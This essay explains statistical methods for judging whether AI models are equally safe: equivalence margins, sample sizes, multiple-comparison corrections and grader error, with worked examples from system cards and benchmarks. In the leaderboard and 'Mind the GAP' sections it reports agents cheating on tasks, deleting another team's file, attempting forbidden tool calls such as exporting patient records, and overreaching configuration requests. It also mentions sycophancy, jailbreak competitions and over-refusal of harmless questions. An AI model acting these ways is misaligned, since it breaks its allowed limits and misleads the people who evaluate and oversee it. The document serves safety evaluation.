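The unpaired test of A against B gave a p-value of 0.27, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from B being 1.5 points better to A being 5.5 points better. The data are compatible with no gap and with A being five points better, so they don't justify reporting "no difference in safety", as many people would from the p-value.

On a small benchmark, few differences between models are statistically significant. If one model passes 45 of 50 items and another passes 40, the second fails twice as often, yet the p-value is 0.16. Treating a non-significant difference as evidence that two models are equally safe therefore gives developers a reason to test on fewer items.

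Rao and Jaggi (2026) avoid this mistake in *BUDGETBENCH*, which tests whether AI agents do as well with a shortened record of their work as with the full one. The scores were nearly the same in a small pilot, but Rao and Jaggi call the question unresolved because "no paired interval establishes equivalence".

### The largest acceptable loss

The same problem arises in drug trials when a new treatment is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one and only needs to be about as good. Investigators then run a non-inferiority trial, for which they first fix a margin. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* defines this margin as the largest acceptable loss of efficacy. After the trial, they check whether the whole confidence interval for the loss is below the margin. The European Medicines Agency asks for a two-sided 95% interval, so a treatment whose true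 loss equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing.

Suppose the margin for a safety benchmark is two points, and B is a cheaper replacement for A. B could be as much as 5.5 points worse than A, so the test does not show that B is non-inferior. If A is instead the replacement for B, the same data show that A is non-inferior but not that it is better, because A is at most 1.5 points worse than B, which is within the margin.

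A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold (software that organises a model's work into steps). Before the test, he registered an equivalence margin of two points in either direction. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the pooled pass rate by 0.8 points. With 60,112 scored replies in the main study, both drops were statistically significant, but they were small enough for the pass rates with and without the scaffold to count as equivalent.

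The pooled result does not hold for every model and benchmark. The third scaffold lowered the pooled rate by 7.3 points, but on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Opposite changes like these can cancel out in an average, so a claim of equal safety in every area requires a test in each one.

### Two one-sided tests

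Non-inferiority requires evidence that the new model is not worse by the margin or more, and equivalence also requires evidence that it is not better by the margin or more. The usual method for showing equivalence is a pair of one-sided tests, often abbreviated TOST, with one test for each direction. The analyst claims equivalence only if both succeed.

Each test usually has a 5% level, with no correction for running two, because the true gap can't be beyond both limits at once and so only one of the tests can give a false positive. This is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between the two limits. For A and B that interval runs from −1.0 to 5.0 points, so the data support equivalence only for margins of more than about five points.

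For most safety decisions the one-sided question is enough, since nobody would reject a new model for being much safer. Equivalence testing suits changes that are meant to leave behaviour unchanged. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) examines one such change, in which a smaller model drafts a larger model's text to speed it up. With a three-point margin, 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The two failures were on tests of knowledge and reasoning where both versions scored 100%. The paper attributes them to the Wald interval, which has zero width at that score. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) instead uses Newcombe's interval for paired results, which keeps a sensible width at 100%.

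An analyst can also let readers choose the margin by reporting the smallest one at which the data would pass both tests, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For A and B, that margin is 5.0 points, so a reader who would accept a difference of only two points can see that the benchmark was too small.

### How many items equivalence takes

Take two models with the same true pass rate p, and let m be the margin. To show non-inferiority, the observed loss has to be at least 1.96 standard errors below m. When the models are truly equal, the observed loss stays below 0.84 standard errors in 80% of tests. For 80% power, m must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors of the difference, which gives:

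n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/m²

If both models have a true pass rate of 95% and the margin is two points, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.095/0.0004, or about 1,860 items per model. At pass rates near 95%, showing that one model is less than two points worse than another takes about as many items as detecting a two-point gap between them.

To show equivalence, the observed gap can't be too far above or below zero. The middle 80% of a bell curve extends 1.28 standard deviations either way, so 1.28 replaces 0.84. At the usual 5% level for each test, 1.64 replaces 1.96, and the required sample size rises to about 2,030.

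If both models answer the same items, the share of discordant items (those that one model passes and the other fails) replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula. The last column below assumes that 4% are discordant. If the models' failures were unrelated, 9.5% would be discordant, and using the same items for both models would not reduce the number needed.

Items for 80% power when both models truly pass 95%:

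| Margin | Non-inferiority, items per model | Equivalence, items per model | Non-inferiority, shared items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 830 | 900 | 350 |
| 2 points | 1,860 | 2,030 | 780 |
| 1 point | 7,460 | 8,140 | 3,140 |
| 0.5 points | 29,800 | 32,500 | 12,600 |

Any true loss also raises the number of items required, because the gap to be detected is then only the distance between that loss and the margin. If the new model is really half a point worse, the number rises from 1,860 to about 3,470, and if it is one point worse, to 8,160. If it is one point better, 750 items are enough. These figures assume that the items are independent. If they came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, the 1,860 would rise to nearly 6,900.

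Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, estimated the discordant share from public data. He collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a version of it compressed to use less memory, on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The median discordant share was 12%, and he calculates from this that showing equivalence within two points requires 1,855 shared items. The correct number is about 2,570, because his formula uses 0.84 where a two-sided claim needs 1.28. With 1,855 items, a test would have 60% power instead of the stated 80%.

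The error affects only his planning figures. The existing data were inconclusive in 71% of the comparisons, showing neither equivalence within two points nor a significant difference.

Singh also found 145 comparisons in which the two versions had exactly the same score, but in 128 of them the versions got different items right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and 17% from wrong to right. On a safety benchmark, a new version could start helping with requests about weapons and stop helping with copyright violations without changing its pass rate, and an equivalence test on the overall rate can't detect this.

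### Who sets the margin?

A developer benefits from a wide margin, which requires fewer test items and allows a larger loss of safety. Someone who answers for the harm, such as a regulator or a customer deploying the model, should therefore choose the margin before seeing the scores. The European Medicines Agency requires trial sponsors to justify their margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and adds that no single rule covers every situation. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of eight percentage points, and a range from 0.5 to 37, among 58 trials that set the margin as a difference between two rates.

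Margins in AI research are often much wider than two points. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on puzzles in English and Korean and allows a difference of ten points, the same tolerance it uses for grading difficulty. Four models had significant gaps of up to 4.8 points, which the paper calls "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) allows a difference of five points among eight models with similar scores, because the gap between these models and another group was 30 to 48 points. That is reasonable for someone choosing between the two groups, but a safety margin has to be based on how much harm the extra failures would do, regardless of the gap to other models.

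Medicine has one way to set the margin. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers trials in which investigators usually can't test for superiority, for example against a placebo. The upper limit for the margin can then be the smallest benefit over placebo that earlier trials of the standard drug leave plausible. A new drug that is worse than the standard one by less than this should still beat a placebo. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the benefit of safety training, measured against the same model without it. That limit would usually be far too generous, because a model could lose most of that benefit and still count as equally safe.

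Margins can also add up over several releases. If the test allows each new version to be two points worse than the last, five releases could lower the pass rate from 98% to 88%. Comparing every version with one fixed reference model prevents this.

### A two-point loss can double the failures

Under a two-point margin, a fall in pass rate from 98% to 96% counts the same as a fall from 70% to 68%, even though the first doubles the number of failures and the second raises it by only 7%.

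*Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* describes a real trial of antibiotics for bone and joint infections. The investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients on intravenous drugs and would accept up to 10% on tablets, so they set a margin of five points. In the article's hypothetical result, treatment fails in 24 of 400 patients on tablets and 20 of 400 on intravenous drugs. The 95% upper limit for the difference is 4.2 points, which is within the margin. But the upper limit for the ratio of the failure rates is 2.1, so the result doesn't rule out that the failure rate is twice as high on tablets. And if intravenous treatment had failed in only 1% of patients, the five-point margin would have allowed six times as many failures on tablets.

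The alternative is to limit the ratio itself. Analysts work with its logarithm, because the interval is then roughly symmetric. If both models have a true failure rate of f and the limit on the ratio is R, the number of items per model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − f)/(f × (ln R)²)

| True pass rate of both models | Rise in failures that a two-point margin allows | Items for a two-point margin | Items for a ratio limit of 1.5 |
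|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 times | 3,530 | 860 |
| 95% | 1.4 times | 1,860 | 1,810 |
| 98% | 2 times | 770 | 4,680 |
| 99% | 3 times | 390 | 9,450 |

As models get safer, a fixed margin in points becomes easier to meet, while a fixed ratio becomes harder to test. The figure of 390 is rough because each model would fail only about four items. In every row, a ratio limit of 1.5 requires about 90 failures per model, and a limit of 2 would require a little over 30. Li, Quartagno and colleagues (2021), in *Choosing and changing the analysis scale in non-inferiority trials*, warn that investigators sometimes overlook how strongly the choice of scale affects the sample size.

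A ratio, however, treats a rise from one failure in a million to two the same as a rise from 5% to 10%, and it is undefined when the old model had no failures. For common, minor failures such as refusing harmless questions, percentage points are probably the better unit. For rare, serious failures, the ratio is closer to what matters, although the table shows that few benchmarks are large enough to test it. A planner can also set both limits, or let the margin shrink as the old model's failure rate falls.

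### "Comparable to the previous model"

System cards often claim that models performed similarly. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 "performs similarly to our previous models" on several kinds of safety test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls the model's results on its standard safety evaluations "broadly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8". If no margin is stated, readers have to decide for themselves how large a difference still counts as similar.

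On single harmful requests without a system prompt, Opus 5 gave a harmless reply 96.34% of the time (± 0.16) and Opus 4.8 97.46% of the time (± 0.13). Even if the ± figures are single standard errors, the 95% interval for the loss is 0.7 to 1.5 points. Opus 5 is therefore clearly worse on this test, as Anthropic acknowledges, but the loss is also clearly less than two points. However, Opus 5 failed 1.44 times as often as Opus 4.8, and the upper limit for that ratio is above 1.5 on either reading of the ± figures. The two models can therefore be called equally safe under a two-point margin, but not under a ratio limit of 1.5.

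The evidence is much weaker for long conversations about child safety. Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 86% (± 4) and Opus 4.8 in 89% (± 3), and the card calls the two comparable. If the ± figures are 95% margins, Opus 5 could be up to eight points worse, and if they are standard errors, it could be almost 13 points worse. Supporting the claim with a five-point margin would take about 610 independent conversations per model, and a two-point margin would take about 3,840. Both models scored 100% on single requests about child safety, but a test that recent models pass completely or almost completely has little power to detect a decline.

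OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as generally "on par with" GPT-5.2 Thinking on a set of difficult requests, apart from two significant improvements. But the pass rate fell from 90.9% to 83.1% on violent content and from 99.1% to 96.6% on sexual content involving minors, where the failure rate almost quadrupled. The results table gives no item counts or confidence intervals. The fall on violent content would be statistically significant with more than about 140 independent items per model, and a smaller test could not support a claim of parity.

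In the same card, the pass rate on erotic image requests fell from 99.5% to 99.0%, a change that OpenAI says had "low statistical significance". Detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 0.5% to 1% takes 4,670 items per model, so on a much smaller test, a real doubling would usually get the same description. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that a decline on hateful image requests "is not statistically significant". In both cases, the upper limit of the confidence interval for the decline would show how large a decline the test could have missed.

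OpenAI also estimated GPT-5.4's failure rates on a sample of conversations representative of ordinary use. For violence, the estimate rose from 0.0108% to 0.0133%, or 25 more failures per million replies. The failure rate rose by 7.8 percentage points (a factor of 1.9) on the difficult requests and by 0.0025 points (a factor of 1.2) in ordinary use. Both the difference and the ratio depended on the set of items, so a margin has to be defined for a particular set. To support "on par" for either set, OpenAI could publish the margin it chose beforehand, the number of independent items in each category and the confidence interval for the paired difference.

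## What can a reader conclude from a published table of safety scores?

A table of ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten models are equally safe and each pair is tested separately at the 5% level, an average of 2.25 pairs will look significantly different, and about 63% of such tables will contain at least one. A reader who picks out the widest gap and then tests it has in effect tested all 45 pairs, so a p-value just under 0.05 is very weak evidence of a real difference. The ordinary test is right for a reader who chose which two models to compare before seeing the scores, because that reader makes only one comparison.

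### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so 45 tests at a level of 0.05/45, or 0.11%, give a false alarm in at most 5% of tables. The 5% limit holds even though the tests share models and items.

The correction reduces statistical power, because z now has to exceed 3.26 instead of 1.96. For two models with pass rates near 90% on 500 items each, the smallest significant gap rises from 3.7 to 6.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 90% and 92%, a benchmark needs about 6,900 items per model instead of 3,200.

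Sture Holm's 1979 method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/45, the second with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. To see why the thresholds can rise, suppose that 30 of the 45 pairs are truly equal. Before the first false alarm, the analyst can have declared at most the other 15 pairs different, so the p-value that causes the false alarm must be below 0.05/30. A p-value that low occurs among the 30 equal pairs in at most 5% of tables, by Bonferroni's argument.

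### Eighteen planned comparisons

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested agents built on six models. An agent passed if it attempted no forbidden tool call, such as exporting patient records. Each model ran under three system prompts: a neutral one, one with added safety instructions and one that encouraged tool use. Comparing each pair of prompts within each model gave 18 planned comparisons.

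All 18 tests had p-values below 0.05, and 16 met the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0028. The other two compared the neutral prompt with the tool-encouraging one, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.007) and Kimi K2.5 (p = 0.017). Both would be significant under Holm's method, because once the 16 smallest p-values have passed, the thresholds for the last two are 0.025 and 0.05.

Whether the attempts were independent matters more for these two results than the choice of correction. Each pass rate comes from about 756 attempts at only 84 different prompts. Claude's pass rate fell from 80% to 74%. If each prompt condition had 252 independent attempts instead of 756, the p-value for that fall would be about 0.11. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their test ignores the similarity between repeated runs. When they kept one random run per configuration, or about 84 per condition, 13 of the 16 surviving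 comparisons remained significant.

They also report a minimum detectable difference of 10 to 13 points, for 252 attempts per group and a single test at the 5% level. At the corrected threshold it would be about 14 to 18 points. In another of their results, blocking forbidden calls did not detectably discourage the models from trying them. No model's pass rate changed by more than 4.5 points, but the test could easily have missed an effect of that size, which is well below the uncorrected minimum.

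### How certain is a rank?

The corrected tests also give an interval for each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. If the tests keep the chance of any false alarm to 5%, all the rank intervals in a table will be correct in at least 95% of tables.

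Under the neutral prompt in *Mind the GAP*, Claude passed 80% of attempts, Grok 4.1 Fast 33%, GPT-5.2 31%, Kimi K2.5 30%, GLM-4.7 23% and DeepSeek V3.2 21%. If the 756 attempts per model were independent, Holm's method would rank Claude first, the next three anywhere from second to fourth, and the last two fifth or sixth. In the worst case, all attempts at the same prompt have the same result, so each model has only 84 independent results. An unpaired test then can't distinguish the bottom five from one another, and each could rank anywhere from second to sixth.

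Claude's first place is secure either way, but it depends heavily on the 74% of attempts in which the model made no tool call. Among attempts with at least one call, all six models had pass rates between 11% and 24%.

### Why the top score is probably too high

The model at the top of a table is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be above its true pass rate because of chance. Suppose ten models all have a true pass rate of 90% and each is tested on its own set of 500 items. The standard error is 1.3 points, and the highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. The top score would therefore average 92.1% and the bottom score 87.9%, although both models would average 90% on new items.

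Luck inflates the leader's score less when all the models are tested on the same items, because a lucky choice of items then helps every model. With the correlation of 0.64 from the paired example of A and B, the average inflation falls from 2.1 points to 1.2. A developer who tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score inflates it in the same way, and readers can't see this in the table.

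When the models truly differ, a rough correction is to pull each score towards the average of the table:

corrected score = average + (1 − error variance/variance of the scores) × (score − average)

If independent scores average 90% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each has a standard error of 1.34 points, the factor is 1 − 1.34²/2² = 0.55. A leader at 93% then has a corrected score of about 91.7%. The formula assumes that the true rates follow a bell curve, so it will lower the score of a truly exceptional model too much.

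### A table with intervals

*ShallowDefend* compares its defence with seven alternatives, including the undefended model, on 3,738 conversations from five benchmarks. An appendix repeats the main results with a 95% interval for every score. With one version of the defence, Qwen3-8B gave safe replies in 93.4% (± 0.9) of conversations, averaged over the benchmarks. With MUSE-D, the best alternative, it did so in 85.7% (± 1.2). The gap is 7.7 points, with a margin of √(0.9² + 1.2²) = 1.5 points. This gives a z of about 10, so the gap would remain statistically significant after correction for any realistic number of comparisons.

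The hardest benchmark has 537 conversations built from attacks written by people. On it, the same version scored 75.2% (± 3.6) and a rival called MTSA scored 70.9% (± 3.8). The difference is 4.3 ± 5.2 points, an interval from −0.9 to 9.5, and p is about 0.11. *ShallowDefend* describes the two as not separated because their intervals overlap. That is a weak argument, but the direct calculation supports the same conclusion. A paired test might still find a difference, since both defences faced the same conversations.

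A second version of the defence averaged 87.6% (± 1.1), 1.9 points above MUSE-D. The paper treats the two as comparable, partly because their intervals overlap on every benchmark. But a direct test of the gap gives an interval of 0.3 to 3.5 points (p = 0.02). Testing against seven rivals needs no correction, because a claim to beat every rival requires all seven tests to succeed. However, the paper makes this claim for two versions of the defence on two models, and a Bonferroni correction for those four claims would lower the threshold to 0.0125, which this result misses. It would remain significant under Holm's method, because the other three leads are far larger. The evidence that this version is better than MUSE-D is moderate, and there is no evidence that the two are equivalent within two points.

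### A leaderboard with 25 scenarios

The cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker are averages over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. The tracker's front page shows the rates without intervals or run counts.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If each of the 25 scenarios had one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 4.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios must have more than one variant. The next table gives Wilson intervals for 125 runs, for 500 runs (an average of four variants per scenario), and for a sample size of 25, which applies in the extreme case where a model either always or never cheats in a given scenario.

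| Model | Runs with cheating | 500 independent runs | 125 independent runs | 25 independent scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.3 to 2.0% | 0.1 to 4.4% | 0.0 to 14.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2.7 to 6.2% | 1.8 to 9.2% | 0.7 to 19.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.9 to 10.7% | 4.4 to 14.1% | 2.2 to 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 58.5 to 66.9% | 54.1 to 70.8% | 43.4 to 78.8% |

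With 500 independent runs, the gaps between Astra, Fable and Neon are all significant if tested one at a time. But the full table has 20 models and therefore 190 pairs, and after a Bonferroni correction for all 190, only Astra's lead over Neon would still be significant of these three gaps. With 125 runs, an uncorrected test finds a significant difference between Astra and Neon (p = 0.01), but not between Fable and either of them.

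If the scenario is the unit of analysis, the conclusion depends on how the cheating was spread across scenarios. A model that always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 8.0%, as Neon did. Fable's 4.1% corresponds to just over one such scenario, and Astra's 0.8% to cheating in one run in five of a single scenario. A permutation test by scenario can't reach the 5% level unless the two models differ on at least six scenarios. If Neon's cheating came from only two or three scenarios, another set of 25 might include none like them and give Neon a perfect score.

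The contrast with Gemini 3.8 Flash holds for every choice of unit. Press coverage such as *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) emphasised that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less. The data support large contrasts like this much better than they support the ranking of the leading models. GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, is only 0.3 points behind Astra.

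Gray Swan's public attack competitions have so many attempts that their results can look more precise than they are. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke through the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The binomial formula gives a margin of less than 0.1 points for a typical model. But only 1,179 people succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each, and someone who finds a trick that works will use it again. People are therefore a better unit than messages for calculating the margin.

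### A 1.7-point gap in a system card

Anthropic's scores for harmful requests are 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 96.34% (± 0.16) for Claude Opus 5, a smaller gap than the one between A and B. If the requests were independent and each was scored as a pass or a fail, ± 0.16 points would imply about 13,800 requests as a standard error, or about 52,900 as a 95% margin.

Even with the smaller number for both models, the gap of 1.67 points has a z of 6.7. Similarity between requests would have to increase the variance almost 12-fold before the gap stopped being significant. The test covers seven languages, so some requests may be translations of others. If every request appeared in all seven languages and always got the same result, the variance would be seven times as large and z would still be 2.5. Opus 5 therefore did better on requests of this kind.

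### Errors by the grader

A larger benchmark reduces sampling error but leaves the grader's mistakes in place. Write p for a model's true failure rate. The detection rate is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly fails. Then:

observed failure rate = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Suppose two models both fail 5% of items and the grader catches 90% of each model's failures. If the grader also wrongly marks 1% of the first model's passes as failures and 3% of the second's, the observed failure rates are 4.5% + 0.95% = 5.45% and 4.5% + 2.85% = 7.35%. The models appear 1.9 points apart, although their true failure rates are equal.

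More items make this mistake more likely. The false gap has about a 23% chance of being statistically significant with 500 independent items per model, and an 80% chance with 2,600.

If the grader has the same error rates for both models, any real gap shrinks but the order stays the same. The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. With rates of 0.9 and 0.02, for example, the observed gap is 0.88 times the true gap. The order can change if the grader reacts to a model's style, for instance by failing replies that describe a danger only to warn about it.

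The grader's overall accuracy can hide this. In the example, its verdicts are right on 98.6% of the first model's replies and 96.7% of the second's, which many people would consider good enough for both. In *Mind the GAP*, a second judge agreed with the automatic scoring of text refusals 97.1% of the time, but in 135 of the 140 disagreements the automatic scorer had missed a refusal that the judge recognised.

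Cartagena and Teixeira also measured false alarms separately for each model, by giving the agents legitimate tasks. Their rules for forbidden tool calls flagged none of Claude's 648 attempts and 92 of DeepSeek's, or 14.2%. They conclude that DeepSeek's pass rate of 21% under the neutral prompt could really be as high as 35%. That bound is looser than it needs to be, because only acceptable attempts can cause false alarms. Solving the formula for p gives:

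true failure rate = (observed failure rate − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If every real failure were detected, DeepSeek's true failure rate would be (79% − 14.2%)/(100% − 14.2%), or 75.5%, so its pass rate would rise only to about 24.5%. This assumes that the 14.2% false-alarm rate also applies to harmful tasks. Some of the flagged calls may also have been real faults. In one case, DeepSeek requested the entire configuration after it had already found the setting it was asked to check.

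The corrections need many human labels. If people check 200 acceptable replies and find that the grader marked six as failures, its estimated false-alarm rate is 3% with a standard error of 1.2 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish 3% from 1%. A random sample of 200 replies from a model that fails 5% of items contains only about ten failures. If the grader catches nine of ten, the Wilson interval for its detection rate is 60% to 98%.

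Changing the judge is an easier check. *ShallowDefend* had five further judges score the conversations. On the 537 human-written attacks, its defence for Qwen3-8B scored between 75.2% and 88.5% depending on the judge. That is a spread of 13 points, while the sampling error on each score is less than 4 points either way. The defence led MTSA by as much as 7.5 points, but under one judge it was 3.0 points behind. The order on this benchmark is therefore uncertain because of both sampling error and the choice of judge.

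*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) measures cheating by agents without using a judge. The benchmark contains planted opportunities to cheat, and a program can detect whether an agent used them. The program detects those cheats reliably, but an agent could still find others.

### Published practice and official guidance

In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on one another. For the other results, readers can't calculate a confidence interval from the counts or adjust it for families of similar items.

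Charts with error bars often don't make clear what the bars represent. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo points out that a bar of one standard error either way corresponds to only about 68% confidence. If two such bars are equally long and just fail to overlap, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

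Arawjo found unlabelled "±" figures on Scale AI's leaderboards, and the research organisation METR labelled its error bars as 95% intervals. An Anthropic chart said its error bars came from "bootstrap sampling within problems" but gave no confidence level. If the bootstrap resamples only the runs of each problem, the bars apply to the fixed-benchmark rate, not the population rate.

Official guidance is recent and voluntary. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The draft includes a section on analysing and reporting results. In July 2026, an international network of government bodies with ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU, published advice for independent testers that still linked to the initial draft.

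The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends that testers report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent). It also recommends using power analysis to choose the number of items, running each item several times, and checking automated judges against human judgements. Following these recommendations would fix many of the problems above, but the document excludes much of what safety tables contain. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards (including automated refusal tests), tests of agents, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also doesn't cover the interpretation of results.

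As a starting point, the network also suggests that testers use 70% to 80% of the items to adjust prompts and settings, and keep 20% to 30% for the final score. This prevents a score that looks good only because someone tuned the test, but it widens the margin of error. On a 500-item benchmark it leaves 100 to 150 items for the final score, and the margin at a pass rate of 90% grows from 2.6 points to between 4.8 and 5.9. The network adds that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages.

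### The figures a table should carry

Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each category of harm, but a table that compares two models needs far fewer. The version below compares A and B, assumes that every item is its own family, and includes invented results from a human check of the grader.

| | Model A | Model B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items passed | 460 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 20 only by A, 10 only by B |
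| Item families, runs per item | 500, one | 500, one | Same items for both |
| Pass rate, 95% interval for new items | 92.0% (89.3 to 94.1) | 90.0% (87.1 to 92.3) | 2.0 points (−0.1 to 4.1) |
| Real failures the grader caught | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 | |
| Acceptable replies the grader failed | 3 of 300 | 9 of 300 | |

A note should give the number of models and benchmarks tested, including any that the table leaves out, so that readers can correct for multiple comparisons.

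Correcting for the grader's errors, shown in the last two rows, shrinks A's lead from 2 points to about 0.2. The grader's false-alarm rate is 1% for A and 3% for B, and its detection rate is 90% for both, so the corrected failure rates are 7.9% for A and 8.0% for B. The correction is itself uncertain, because the difference between three false alarms for A and nine for B has a p-value of about 0.14.
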